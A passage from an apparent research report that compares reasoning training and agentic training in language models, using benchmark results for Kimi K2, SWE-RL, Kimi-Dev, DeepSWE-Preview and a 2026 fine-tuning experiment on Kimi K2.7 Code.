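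DeepSeek could answer much of this question with models it has already trained. V3.2's mathematics specialist and agent specialists all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, and each had large-scale reinforcement learning in its own field. Testing the mathematics specialist on software repair and the coding agent on mathematics would measure transfer in both directions, at a larger scale than any academic experiment has.

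## Kimi K2 and other open models: agentic training before long reasoning

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took DeepSeek's two steps in the opposite order. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, an open-weight model trained to use tools, which answers without a long chain of thought. In November it released Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length between actions. The first model is therefore a test of whether agents need long reasoning to perform well.

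K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Its architecture closely follows DeepSeek-V3's, so a natural comparison is V3-0324, which DeepSeek released in March 2025 and which does not use long chains of thought.

### How Moonshot taught K2 to use tools

Ordinary text contains few examples of someone working through a task with tools, so Moonshot generated its own. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the company collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then set up thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools, and gave each agent tasks with a rubric listing what a successful attempt had to achieve.

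A language model played the user, and a simulator generated the tools' outputs. The simulator tracked the effects of earlier calls and, by design, sometimes produced partial failures. A judge model then checked each trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successes. For coding, the agents worked in real software environments and ran real tests. The process could produce tens of thousands of examples for K2 to imitate.

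Some tool calls failed and only successful attempts were kept, so the examples probably include agents recovering from failures. The Countdown experiments suggested that reinforcement learning needs some such examples to build on. But these failures came from the tools, so the examples may teach agents less about correcting their own mistakes.

Moonshot also trained K2 to imitate answers that didn't involve tools. It used K1.5, its earlier reasoning model, and other specialist models to write candidate answers. K2 therefore learned partly from a model that already had reasoning training, much as V3 had learned from R1.

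### Reinforcement learning with a limit on length

Moonshot then ran reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together, including mathematics, logic puzzles, competitive programming and software repair. It built the repair environments from issues and fixes on GitHub, and its system could run more than 10,000 environments at once. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria. Moonshot kept updating K2's judgement with results from tasks that could be checked.

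The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training adjusts it to reduce the average over those attempts of

( r − r̄ − τ × ln( p_new / p_old ) )²

Here r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem. The model gave the attempt a probability of p_old before the update and gives it p_new afterwards, and τ controls how far one update can go. Training pushes ln(p_new / p_old) toward (r − r̄) / τ, where the expression is zero. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, so r̄ is 0.25. With τ set to 1, training pushes to make the successful attempts about 2.1 times as likely and the failed ones about 0.78 times as likely. If all eight fail, the target is no change. Moonshot therefore chose reasoning problems that K2 could already solve some of the time.

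Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes a model's answers longer. Moonshot limited this by setting a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cutting off and penalising any answer that exceeded it. It did this because longer answers often weren't worth the extra computation outside reasoning problems.

K2's training also included mathematics and short programs, so it isn't an example of agentic training alone, but the model had to keep its working fairly short. *Kimi K2* credits the tool-use demonstrations with a significant improvement, but its main tables give scores only for the base model and the finished one. The tables therefore don't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

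### A good agent without long reasoning

Moonshot tested K2 on SWE-bench Verified in two setups. In the first, a harness called Agentless took the model through fixed stages. In the second, the model chose its own actions, using a command line and an editor. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much a model gains from choosing its own actions. All the models in the table ran without a thinking mode, and Anthropic reported Claude's score for the second setup.

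| Model | Repair, fixed stages | Repair, free to act | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 33.9% |

When free to choose their own actions, K2 scored 14 points higher, V3-0324 scored two points higher, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 did worse. K2 and V3-0324 had almost the same mathematics scores, but their scores as agents differed by 27 points. Claude Opus 4 was the best agent in the table and the second worst at mathematics. The ability to solve competition problems without long reasoning therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well a model will repair software when it has to decide what to do next.

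Of the 27-point gap between K2 and V3-0324, 15 points also appear with fixed stages. Better pretraining could explain part of that, since K2's base model beat V3's by 15 points on a set of short programming tests. But pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because K2's base model was also better at mathematics, and the finished models were nearly equal in that subject. Agentic training is the obvious candidate for the remaining 12 points, although Moonshot's harness may have suited its own model better.

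K2 shows that a model can be a good agent without writing long chains of thought when it is used. It doesn't show that reasoning training is unnecessary, because K2 reasons well. It scored 69.6% on the 2024 AIME, below R1's 79.8%, but beat R1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.1% to 71.5%. In most of these tests it could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, which leaves room for a lot of intermediate reasoning.

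### What K2 Thinking added

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the new model's coding scores. The best available mathematics figure comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a mock version of the AIME. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the other two scores. An article from United Nations University reports the customer service score, and DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports the score on Humanity's Last Exam.

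| Test | K2 | K2 Thinking | Odds of success multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 71.3% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3% | 61.1% | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 25.0% | 47.1% | 2.7 |
| τ²-bench, telephone customers | 65.8% | 93% | 6.9 |
| AIME 2025 / mock AIME 2025 | 49.5% | 84.3% | 5.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 4.7% | 22.3% | 5.8 |

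The mathematics row compares two different tests, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the gain. R1 scored 58.3% on CAISI's mock competition, well below its result on the real 2024 competition, so the mock version seems harder.

The gains in the first and fifth rows are nearly the same as those from V3 to R1, which multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3 in software repair and six in mathematics. They are similar even though DeepSeek added long reasoning to a model with little practice as an agent and Moonshot added it to one with a lot. If agentic training made long reasoning much more valuable, as in the invented table of four time horizons, K2 should have gained more than V3 in software repair, but it didn't on this test.

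The results on the other agent tests are less clear. Multilingual code repair and command-line work improved more, perhaps because they leave more for the model to work out, but the Terminal-Bench harness also changed between the two models. The gain on the phone-support test was as large as any in mathematics. Diagnosing a lost phone connection takes a series of deductions, so longer thinking could well help. But the test also pairs an agent with a simulated user and a set of tools, much like the data Moonshot generated for K2, so more training on such data would also help.

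The step from K2 to K2 Thinking may well have included such training. Moonshot describes the new model as "built as a thinking agent" and attributes its progress to scaling both thinking tokens and tool calls. The context window also doubled, to 256,000 tokens. The gains in the table are therefore an upper estimate of what reasoning contributed, and the small gain on SWE-bench Verified suggests that reasoning contributed little on that benchmark.

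On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised scores at least as much as thinking did. K2 Thinking went from 22.3% without tools to 44.9% with search, a browser and Python, and GPT-5 went from 26.5% to 41.7%. GPT-5 scored higher without tools and K2 Thinking scored higher with them, although Moonshot measured both scores with tools and Artificial Analysis measured both without.

### A time horizon of about an hour

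METR added K2 Thinking to its results in November 2025, with a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on the original suite. Moonshot advertises that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without help. So a model can make hundreds of tool calls in a row and still fail about half of METR's tasks that take a person about an hour.

The figure may be too low. METR ran K2 Thinking through an outside host, Novita AI, because its private tasks require a host that keeps no data. Any fault in how Novita AI ran the model could have lowered the result.

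CAISI's results allow a comparison of horizons with both mathematics and software repair, because it tested all the models itself.

| Model | Mock AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | METR's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 63.0% | 137 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.3% | 56.2% | 58 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.3% | 44.6% | 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 66.7% | about 80 minutes |
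| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.3% | 25.4% | 27 minutes |

K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 by nearly 18 points in mathematics but had a shorter horizon. The five models' software repair scores follow almost the same order as their horizons, with only GPT-5 and Opus 4 swapped, while Opus 4 is next to last in mathematics. One model accounts for most of that contrast, and software repair resembles METR's tasks more than mathematics does. But the same pattern appeared in mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in mathematics and had half of Opus 4's horizon.

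METR didn't publish a horizon for K2, so the contribution of long reasoning has to be estimated from the benchmarks. With the rough conversion used for DeepSeek's models, the gain on SWE-bench Verified would lengthen the horizon by about a third, and the gain on Terminal-Bench would triple it. Working backwards from 58 minutes would give K2 a horizon between 19 and 43 minutes, compared with 23 for V3-0324. That range is too wide to tell whether agentic training or long reasoning lengthened Moonshot's horizon more.

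### Which comparisons the developers print

Moonshot reported a score of 71.3% for K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 56.2%. That 15-point gap is almost three times the gain from K2 to K2 Thinking. CAISI's tests seem stricter in general, since Opus 4 also scored lower there than in Anthropic's own results, but only by six points. Moonshot used an in-house harness with a rewritten system prompt and limits on how much text the tools could take up. When each company adapts the harness to its own model, small differences between their published scores are nearly worthless.

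*Kimi K2* compares K2 only with models that have their thinking modes switched off. This is reasonable because K2 has no thinking mode, and it helps here by holding thinking roughly constant. But it also gives K2 the best AIME 2025 score in the table, although several reasoning models at the time were far better at mathematics. Moonshot also modelled its tool-use data on the framework behind ACEBench, one of the two tool-use benchmarks on which it reported K2's scores.

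Some of Moonshot's other choices made its own model compare less favorably. It retested GPT-5 on a set of olympiad problems and used the resulting 76% instead of the 65.6% in the benchmark's own paper. It also blocked K2 Thinking from visiting Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, during Humanity's Last Exam. With access, the model scored 51.3% instead of 44.9%, and Moonshot warns that leaked answers may be the reason. An agent with tools can score higher on reasoning questions just by finding the answers.

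### Moonshot's later models

After K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI combined the two kinds of model in *Kimi K2.5*, which has both an instant and a thinking mode. It can also run as a "swarm", in which the model directs up to 100 copies of itself through as many as 1,500 tool calls. The swarm finishes complex tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This speedup doesn't in itself lengthen the time horizon, because parallel work doesn't count as one long task.

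K2.7 Code, a specialised coding model, followed in June 2026, and Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, so pretraining changed as well.

The current release, K3.1 Pro, is easier to interpret. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, it is K3 with further post-training, and it came out only three months after K3, so pretraining probably explains little of the difference. Franzen reports that it overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability and improved most on tasks that take repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. More agentic training would be expected to produce that pattern of improvement, although better reasoning would also help with debugging.

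Moonshot released the model's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so other developers can now add their own agentic training.

### Agent transcripts in pretraining

K2 learned to imitate examples of agents at work before its reinforcement learning began. Developers can also introduce such examples earlier, during pretraining. Finished code leaves out the planning and revision that produced it, so Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to reconstruct those steps for about 300,000 GitHub projects.

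Given each project, a language model wrote a story of how an agent might have built it. In the story, a main agent describes what the project should do and plans the files in order. Other agents then write one file each, after reading any files it depends on. The researchers replaced the invented file contents with the real ones but kept the invented thoughts. In a second version, they also refined the thoughts, keeping a change only if it made the real code easier to predict.

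They then continued pretraining copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 20 billion tokens. The copies' training data was the same except for 12%, which was either raw code or reconstructed trajectories from the same projects.

| Test | Raw code | Trajectories | Refined trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent skills (APTBench) | 29.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 34.8% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
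| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.0% |

The gains are small. The improvement on HumanEval amounts to three or four of its 164 problems, and the model is too weak at competition mathematics for a rise of 1.5 points to mean much. APTBench breaks agents' work into separate questions, such as which tool to call or where a bug is, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that the model would finish more tasks.

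The trajectories also show the model being trained a lot of orderly planning but no failed tests or second attempts, and responding to failure seems to be the hardest part of an agent's work to learn. The imaginary agents can read and write files, but they have no tool for running anything. And because Zeng and colleagues substitute the real code, every file is right the first time.

Still, the study makes it harder to separate models with agentic training from models without it. Under the narrow definition used here, even the copy trained on trajectories has had none, since it never acted and saw the result, but it has read billions of tokens about agents at work. If a developer did the same with a much larger model and better transcripts, later mathematics training might appear to turn the model into an agent when it had only helped the model make better use of what it learned in pretraining.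 A developer who wanted strong reasoning with little autonomy would then have to filter the pretraining data as well as leave out the agent environments.

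## Reinforcement learning on software repair as a mixture of both

A software repair can be checked, like the answer to a mathematics problem, but developers usually make one by searching a project, running its code and editing its files. Training on repair can therefore resemble reasoning training or agentic training, depending on how much of this work the model does itself.

Three systems from 2025 cover most of the range. With SWE-RL, Meta trained a model to write a whole fix in one response, and never ran the result. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Dev also learned from single responses, but its developers ran tests to score them and later turned the model into an agent. DeepSWE-Preview, from Together AI and a group called Agentica, practised as an agent in working copies of real projects. (It has no connection with the DeepSWE benchmark on which DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash.)

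### SWE-RL: a reward for resembling the human fix

Meta started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that does not reason at length. Meta collected about 11 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub and selected bug fixes that came with a description of the problem. The model receives the description and the full contents of the files the developer changed, along with some related files that needed no change. It reasons about the bug and writes replacement code.

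A badly formatted response earns −1. Otherwise the reward is the similarity between the model's patch and the human one, which a standard Python text-comparison tool calculates as

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

Suppose the human fix is the single line "if n > 0:", where n is a whole number. The equivalent line "if n >= 1:" scores 0.84, but "if n < 0:", which does the opposite, scores 0.89. Real patches are longer, but the same weakness remains, and *SWE-RL* acknowledges that the reward may discourage correct solutions that look different from the human fix. However, the reward can be computed without installing or running the project. Meta also tried giving 1 point for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but the model almost never produced an exact match and learned less.

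Training took 1,600 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. For comparison, Meta trained another copy of the model to imitate worked solutions based on the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and chat data.

| Test | Original Llama | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, one edit, correct files given | 5.4% | 29.6% | 34.8% |
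| Correctly formatted edits on that test | 12.2% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH), strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH), lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Short programs (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The jump from 5.4% to 34.8% is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the original model rarely produced an edit in the right format. When it did, the edit worked 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the trained model, though the original may have managed the format mostly on easier issues. The lead over imitation, 5.2 points or 26 of the 500 issues, is more informative.

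The gain in mathematics also falls, from 10.5 points to 2.8, when the grader accepts a second common answer format instead of only one. Training on repair seems to have helped a little with mathematics and considerably with working out what a program does, although imitation did nearly as well on predicting output.

Meta's model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 candidate patches per issue and using generated tests to choose among them. With 20 candidates, it scored 33.6%. The model also had to find the relevant files and write the tests, and its reinforcement learning had covered neither task. However, a fixed program set the order of the steps, so the model never had to respond to a result.

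### Kimi-Dev: single responses first, then an agent

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides repair into two roles, one that fixes the bug and one that writes a test to reproduce it. In each role, the model first locates the right files and then edits them, using a single response for each step.

The model started as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which was pretrained further on about 150 billion tokens, many of them from real code changes, and then trained to imitate R1's reasoning on repair problems. Reinforcement learning covered only the editing step. A fix earned 1 point if it passed all the tests for the issue. A test earned 1 point if it failed on the faulty code and passed with the developers' own fix applied. The reward therefore came from running the code, but the model never saw the output.

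Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when working in fixed stages, with 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests per issue. R1, which is nine times as large, scored 49.2% in the same setting. R1's reinforcement learning had concentrated on mathematics and short programs, so the subject of the training problems evidently matters a lot, even when every problem takes one response. Kimi-Dev's extra pretraining on code changes probably explains part of its lead.

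To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate 5,016 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired software. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of the issues on the first attempt, with up to 100 turns per issue. It had received no agentic training by the narrow definition used here, which excludes imitation, though the model it imitated may well have had a lot.

The researchers call the earlier single-response training a "skill prior". In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the data, and a little data is enough if the prior is good. Here the data are agent trajectories. Yang and colleagues argue that locating a fault, editing code and reconsidering a mistake are the same skills whether a program or the model decides what comes next. These skills are also easier to train one response at a time, because a single pass or fail after dozens of actions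 gives little information about which actions were good.

They tested the idea by giving the same trajectories to the original Qwen model. The counts below cover three attempts at each of 500 issues.

| | Original Qwen, then trajectories | Kimi-Dev, then trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved when the agent first finished its edit | 484 | 605 |
| Added during the rest of the attempt | 94 | 113 |
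| Total | 578 (38.5%) | 718 (47.9%) |

The skill prior thus adds about nine points. It also reduces the amount of data needed. Kimi-Dev used only 100 trajectories to match the first-attempt score that the original model reached with all 5,016.

Most of the benefit came from a better first edit, which accounts for 121 of the 140 extra successes. Recovery from an unsuccessful first edit improved less, with Kimi-Dev going on to solve the issue about 13% of the time and the original model about 9%. That difference could still determine whether an issue was solved. In one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, a setting was missing from a parent class that the issue report didn't name. With fixed stages, Kimi-Dev failed to find the right file in 40 attempts. As an agent, it also got the first edit wrong, but its test script showed that the fault was still there. It then wrote a program to list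 every parent class and found the one without the setting. Agents built with the same trajectories from the model's three earlier stages never found it.

Reinforcement learning may account for only a small part of the nine points. A copy whose training stopped after the extra pretraining performed about as well as the finished model once both had been trained to imitate 200 trajectories. The extra pretraining also included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, in which a model opened and searched files but couldn't run anything. These tokens were repeated four times, so they made up more than a quarter of the 150 billion tokens.

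### DeepSWE-Preview: practice in working projects

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes agentic training with no imitation beforehand. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, could already reason at length. For each of 4,500 tasks, it received a working copy of a software project and four tools, for running commands, searching, editing files and submitting. It earned 1 point if its changes passed selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

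After 200 updates, Qwen3-32B's first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%. The advertised score of 59% comes from choosing among 16 attempts. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so the model made about 100,000 attempts in all. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 9,200 processor-hours. By the rough conversion used for DeepSeek's models, the first-attempt gain would nearly triple the time horizon, a far larger increase than from V3 to R1. Part of the gain may again come from learning the format, since Qwen3-32B had not been trained with this harness before the run.

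The model learned to reason less at each step and take more steps. It often used about 2,000 tokens to work out the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 to scroll through a file. Raising the limit on the length of an attempt from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added at most two points.

Reasoning may still have been necessary for the training to work. The successful run had Qwen3's thinking mode on, according to Agentica's *DeepSWE Preview*, the page that accompanies the downloadable model. Together AI's post reports that the same kind of reinforcement learning brought limited improvement with thinking off. This is one of the few direct hints that agentic training does more for a model that reasons at length, but the post gives no score for that run and suggests that the model may have been too small to do well without thinking. Reinforcement learning also brought no improvement after 100 updates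 when the model had first imitated Claude's trajectories, so other training choices mattered too.

### Four scales instead of two boxes

Competition programming is usually counted as reasoning training, and DeepSWE-Preview clearly had agentic training. The other two systems are harder to place.

| Training | Turns | Use of execution | Lasting changes to the environment | Length of an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
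| Competition programming | one | tests set the reward | none | often tens of thousands of tokens |
| SWE-RL | one | none | none | up to 16,000 tokens |
| Kimi-Dev's reinforcement learning | one | tests set the reward | none | up to 64,000 tokens |
| DeepSWE-Preview | up to 100 | model sees results, and tests set the reward | files stay changed | up to 64,000 tokens |

The limits for the three repair systems include the files in the prompt, and DeepSWE-Preview's turns and length are those of its main evaluation.

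The four scales give different orders. SWE-RL uses problems from real projects, but in its use of execution it is further from agent work than competition programming is. Length in tokens hardly separates reasoning from agency. DeepSeek's Speciale, trained only on reasoning, used an average of 77,000 tokens per competitive programming problem, more than DeepSWE-Preview could use on a whole repair.

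The number of turns and lasting changes go together in this table, but they don't have to. An agent searching the web may take a hundred turns and change nothing. It practices looking for information and dropping a failed search, but not repairing damage. The third scale therefore matters separately for long tasks, because an error that changes a file or an account can make every later step harder.

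A long chain of thought that calls a code interpreter is hard to classify. rStar2-Agent, the mathematics model that could run Python, is towards the agentic end of the first two scales but not of the third. Its training was agentic by the definition used here, but the output of its programs followed from code the model had written, so in principle it could have worked out every result without running them.

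It is therefore better to classify training by whether the tool returns facts that the model couldn't have deduced than by whether the model has a tool. By that test, rStar2-Agent is closer to reasoning training, which fits its lack of improvement at function calling. Training with the same interpreter would be closer to agentic training if the task were to inspect an unfamiliar dataset. DeepSeek classified tasks differently, counting problems solved in code notebooks among V3.2's agent tasks.

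### The same gains, sorted in different ways

Whether coding is counted as reasoning or agentic training can decide how much of the progress reasoning training seems to explain. In the most informative gain from each of the three systems, SWE-RL beat imitation by 5.2 points, Kimi-Dev's earlier training added 9.3 points to the agent's score, and DeepSWE-Preview gained 19.2. The total of 33.7 points only illustrates the effect of classification, since it isn't any real model's improvement and the three gains have different baselines.

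| Rule for calling training agentic | Gains left to reasoning | Reasoning's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model takes more than one turn | SWE-RL and Kimi-Dev, 14.5 points | 43% |
| Running code affects the training | SWE-RL, 5.2 points | 15% |
| The problems come from real software projects | none | 0% |

The developers' own descriptions would support putting reasoning's share at 100%. Meta's paper is about "advancing LLM reasoning", Yang and colleagues call their single-response training "reasoning-intensive", and Together AI describes its result as "pure RL-driven reasoning". None of these labels is unreasonable, but an estimate of reasoning's share means little without the rule for what counts as reasoning training.

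The problem also arises within a single model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained small models in successive stages. Their software stage belongs near SWE-RL on the scales because it uses fixed repair steps and a reward that doesn't require running the code. The table shows how scores on SWE-bench Verified changed.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
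| --- | --- | --- |
| Score after imitation | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Human preferences | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, competition programming and software repair | +8.9 | +4.7 |
| Final score | 37.2% | 43.1% |

If single-response repair counts as reasoning training, reasoning training accounts for 80% of the smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning and 55% of the larger model's. If it counts as agentic training, reasoning training accounts only for the gain from mathematics and competition programming. That gain isn't zero, because Wang and colleagues find that the mathematics stage improved software repair.

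Half of the larger model's gain came from training on human preferences, which is neither reasoning training nor agentic training. It made answers shorter and less repetitive, although the prompts contained no mathematics or code. Anyone comparing only reasoning and agentic training would attribute this improvement to one of them.

A developer who wants to limit autonomy might ban training in executable environments. This would rule out DeepSWE-Preview but not SWE-RL, for which Meta needed only the public history of code changes. Kimi-Dev suggests that a model with the repair skills such training teaches can then become a much better agent after imitating as few as 100 trajectories.

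### The successors in 2026

Meta has since moved its method to the agentic end of the range. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a paper presented at a 2026 conference, gave one model two jobs. It first explores a project with a command line and an editor and plants a bug. It then tries to repair bugs of this kind, with tests in place of a written description of the fault. If a share s of the repair attempts succeeds, planting the bug earns

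1 − 1.8 × s

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs in one attempt out of eight, −0.8 for one that it always or never repairs, and −1 for an invalid bug. The bugs can therefore get harder as the model improves.

Some failed repairs become new problems, so the model also practises on code that an earlier attempt has left broken. This is closer to training the model to recover from its own mistakes than anything in the three earlier systems, though the model starts a new attempt rather than continuing the old one. The method added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks use ordinary issue descriptions, which the model hadn't seen during self-play. Wei and colleagues found that the method also beat reinforcement learning on human-written issues and tests in the same environments.

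*daVinci-Dev* (2026) builds on Kimi-Dev's recipe by making the extra pretraining more like an agent's work. It bundles each edit with the files a developer would have needed to read first, and adds trajectories from working environments. With imitation and no reinforcement learning, its 72-billion-parameter model scores 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified and its 32-billion-parameter model 56.1%, compared with 48.6% for Kimi-Dev as an agent. With a weaker set of trajectories to imitate, pretraining on the bundled edits alone raised the score from 38.0% to 46.4%.

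Other developers have adopted similar pretraining. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model kept improving as it trained on more trajectories from real projects, collected with five harnesses. Agent trajectories made up only a small share of the extra pretraining for Nvidia's latest mid-sized model. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), they made little difference in Nvidia's usual test harness, where the model already did well, and helped more with robustness across other harnesses, so an evaluation in one familiar harness could miss most of the benefit.

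The best open-weight models are now well ahead of all three 2025 systems. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice DeepSWE-Preview's first-attempt score. Kimi K2.7 Code reaches 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro after further agentic training by Mehta and colleagues.

Nvidia's newer recipe, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also makes it easier to separate reasoning training from agentic training. Competition programming and software repair are still separate stages, but the repair stage now trains the model to act as an agent. Comparing software scores from just before and just after that stage would measure what agentic practice added to a model that had already been through the reasoning stages.

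## Agentic training added to a model that already reasons

Anyone who downloads an open-weight reasoning model can add the agentic training its developer left out. An October 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much effort that takes. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which also produced the office-work study, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 agent tasks and tested it on six benchmarks.

K2.7 Code always thinks before it answers. If a user of Moonshot's coding tool turns thinking off, the tool switches to an older model. K2.7 Code had also already been trained as an agent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) describes it as an "agentic model built for long-horizon software engineering", and Moonshot has been training its models to use tools since K2. The experiment therefore measures what more agentic training adds to a model that already has plenty of both reasoning and agentic training.

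### A reward for finishing without breaking anything

Experts wrote all the tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model gets a copy of a real software project and a request for a change. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, and further tests check that everything that worked before still works. In the other 700, the model has to produce something in a working computer environment, and a hidden program inspects the result. The instructions list each requirement separately, including edge cases and things that must not change. The model never sees the tests for the requested behaviour or a reference solution, so it has to decide how to check its own work.

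The reward for an attempt is

R = requested checks passed / all requested checks

if every test of existing behaviour passes, and 0 if any of them fails. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. The model can't make up for breaking an old feature by adding new ones.

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks, where every attempt may fail. The model would then learn nothing from pass-or-fail scores, but with partial credit, an attempt that meets nine requirements still scores higher than one that meets six.

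Mehta and colleagues left the model's own parameters alone and trained an adapter, a set of extra numbers that modifies them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W, the trained one multiplies by

W + B × A

B has only 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W has 7,000 rows and 2,000 columns, training adjusts 288,000 numbers, about 2% of the 14 million it leaves fixed.

The model went through the tasks once, with no imitation training beforehand. In each of 108 rounds, it made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. That is about 13,800 attempts in total, roughly a seventh as many as DeepSWE-Preview made. The run used 64 Nvidia H200 processors.

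### Gains on six benchmarks

Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon. In DeepSWE, agents must build new features for existing projects, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. In SWE-Marathon, agents must build complete systems, some of which experts estimate would take a person up to 400 hours.

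| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
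| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% (1 task) | 25.0% (5 tasks) | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The trained model's score on Terminal-Bench 3 leaves out eight attempts that failed because of the harness. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 10.8%.

Three of the six intervals include zero, so no single row is strong evidence, but the results together are hard to explain by chance variation in testing. Because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, the six rows cover only five independent sets of tasks. The pooled gain across those five is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0.

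By the rough conversion used for DeepSeek's models, the gain on SWE-bench Pro would lengthen the time horizon by about 25%, the gain on DeepSWE would lengthen it by about 85%, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would multiply it by 2.5. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, these increases equal between one and five months of progress at the frontier, depending on the benchmark.

The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so using the public figure makes their gain look smaller. These two scores, from the same model in the same harness, differ by 4.5 points, which is almost as much as the gain on SWE-bench Pro, though DeepSWE is a much smaller test. The pooled gain is still statistically significant without DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1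 (p = 0.02).

The outside baseline matters more for the claim that the skill carries over to other harnesses. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon use harnesses that differ much from the one used in training. One of those comparisons relies on the outside baseline, and the other on four extra tasks solved out of 20.

### Nearly finished failures

When the original model failed on DeepSWE, it had usually done most of the work. Among the 83 failed attempts in Surge AI's own run, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the attempts broke nothing that had worked before.

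When a task has many requirements, small chances of missing each one compound, much as small error rates do over many steps. Suppose each task had 20 requirements and the model's chance of meeting each one was the same and independent of the others. To raise its success rate on whole tasks from 26.5% to 43.4%, the model would only have to meet each requirement 95.9% of the time instead of 93.6%.

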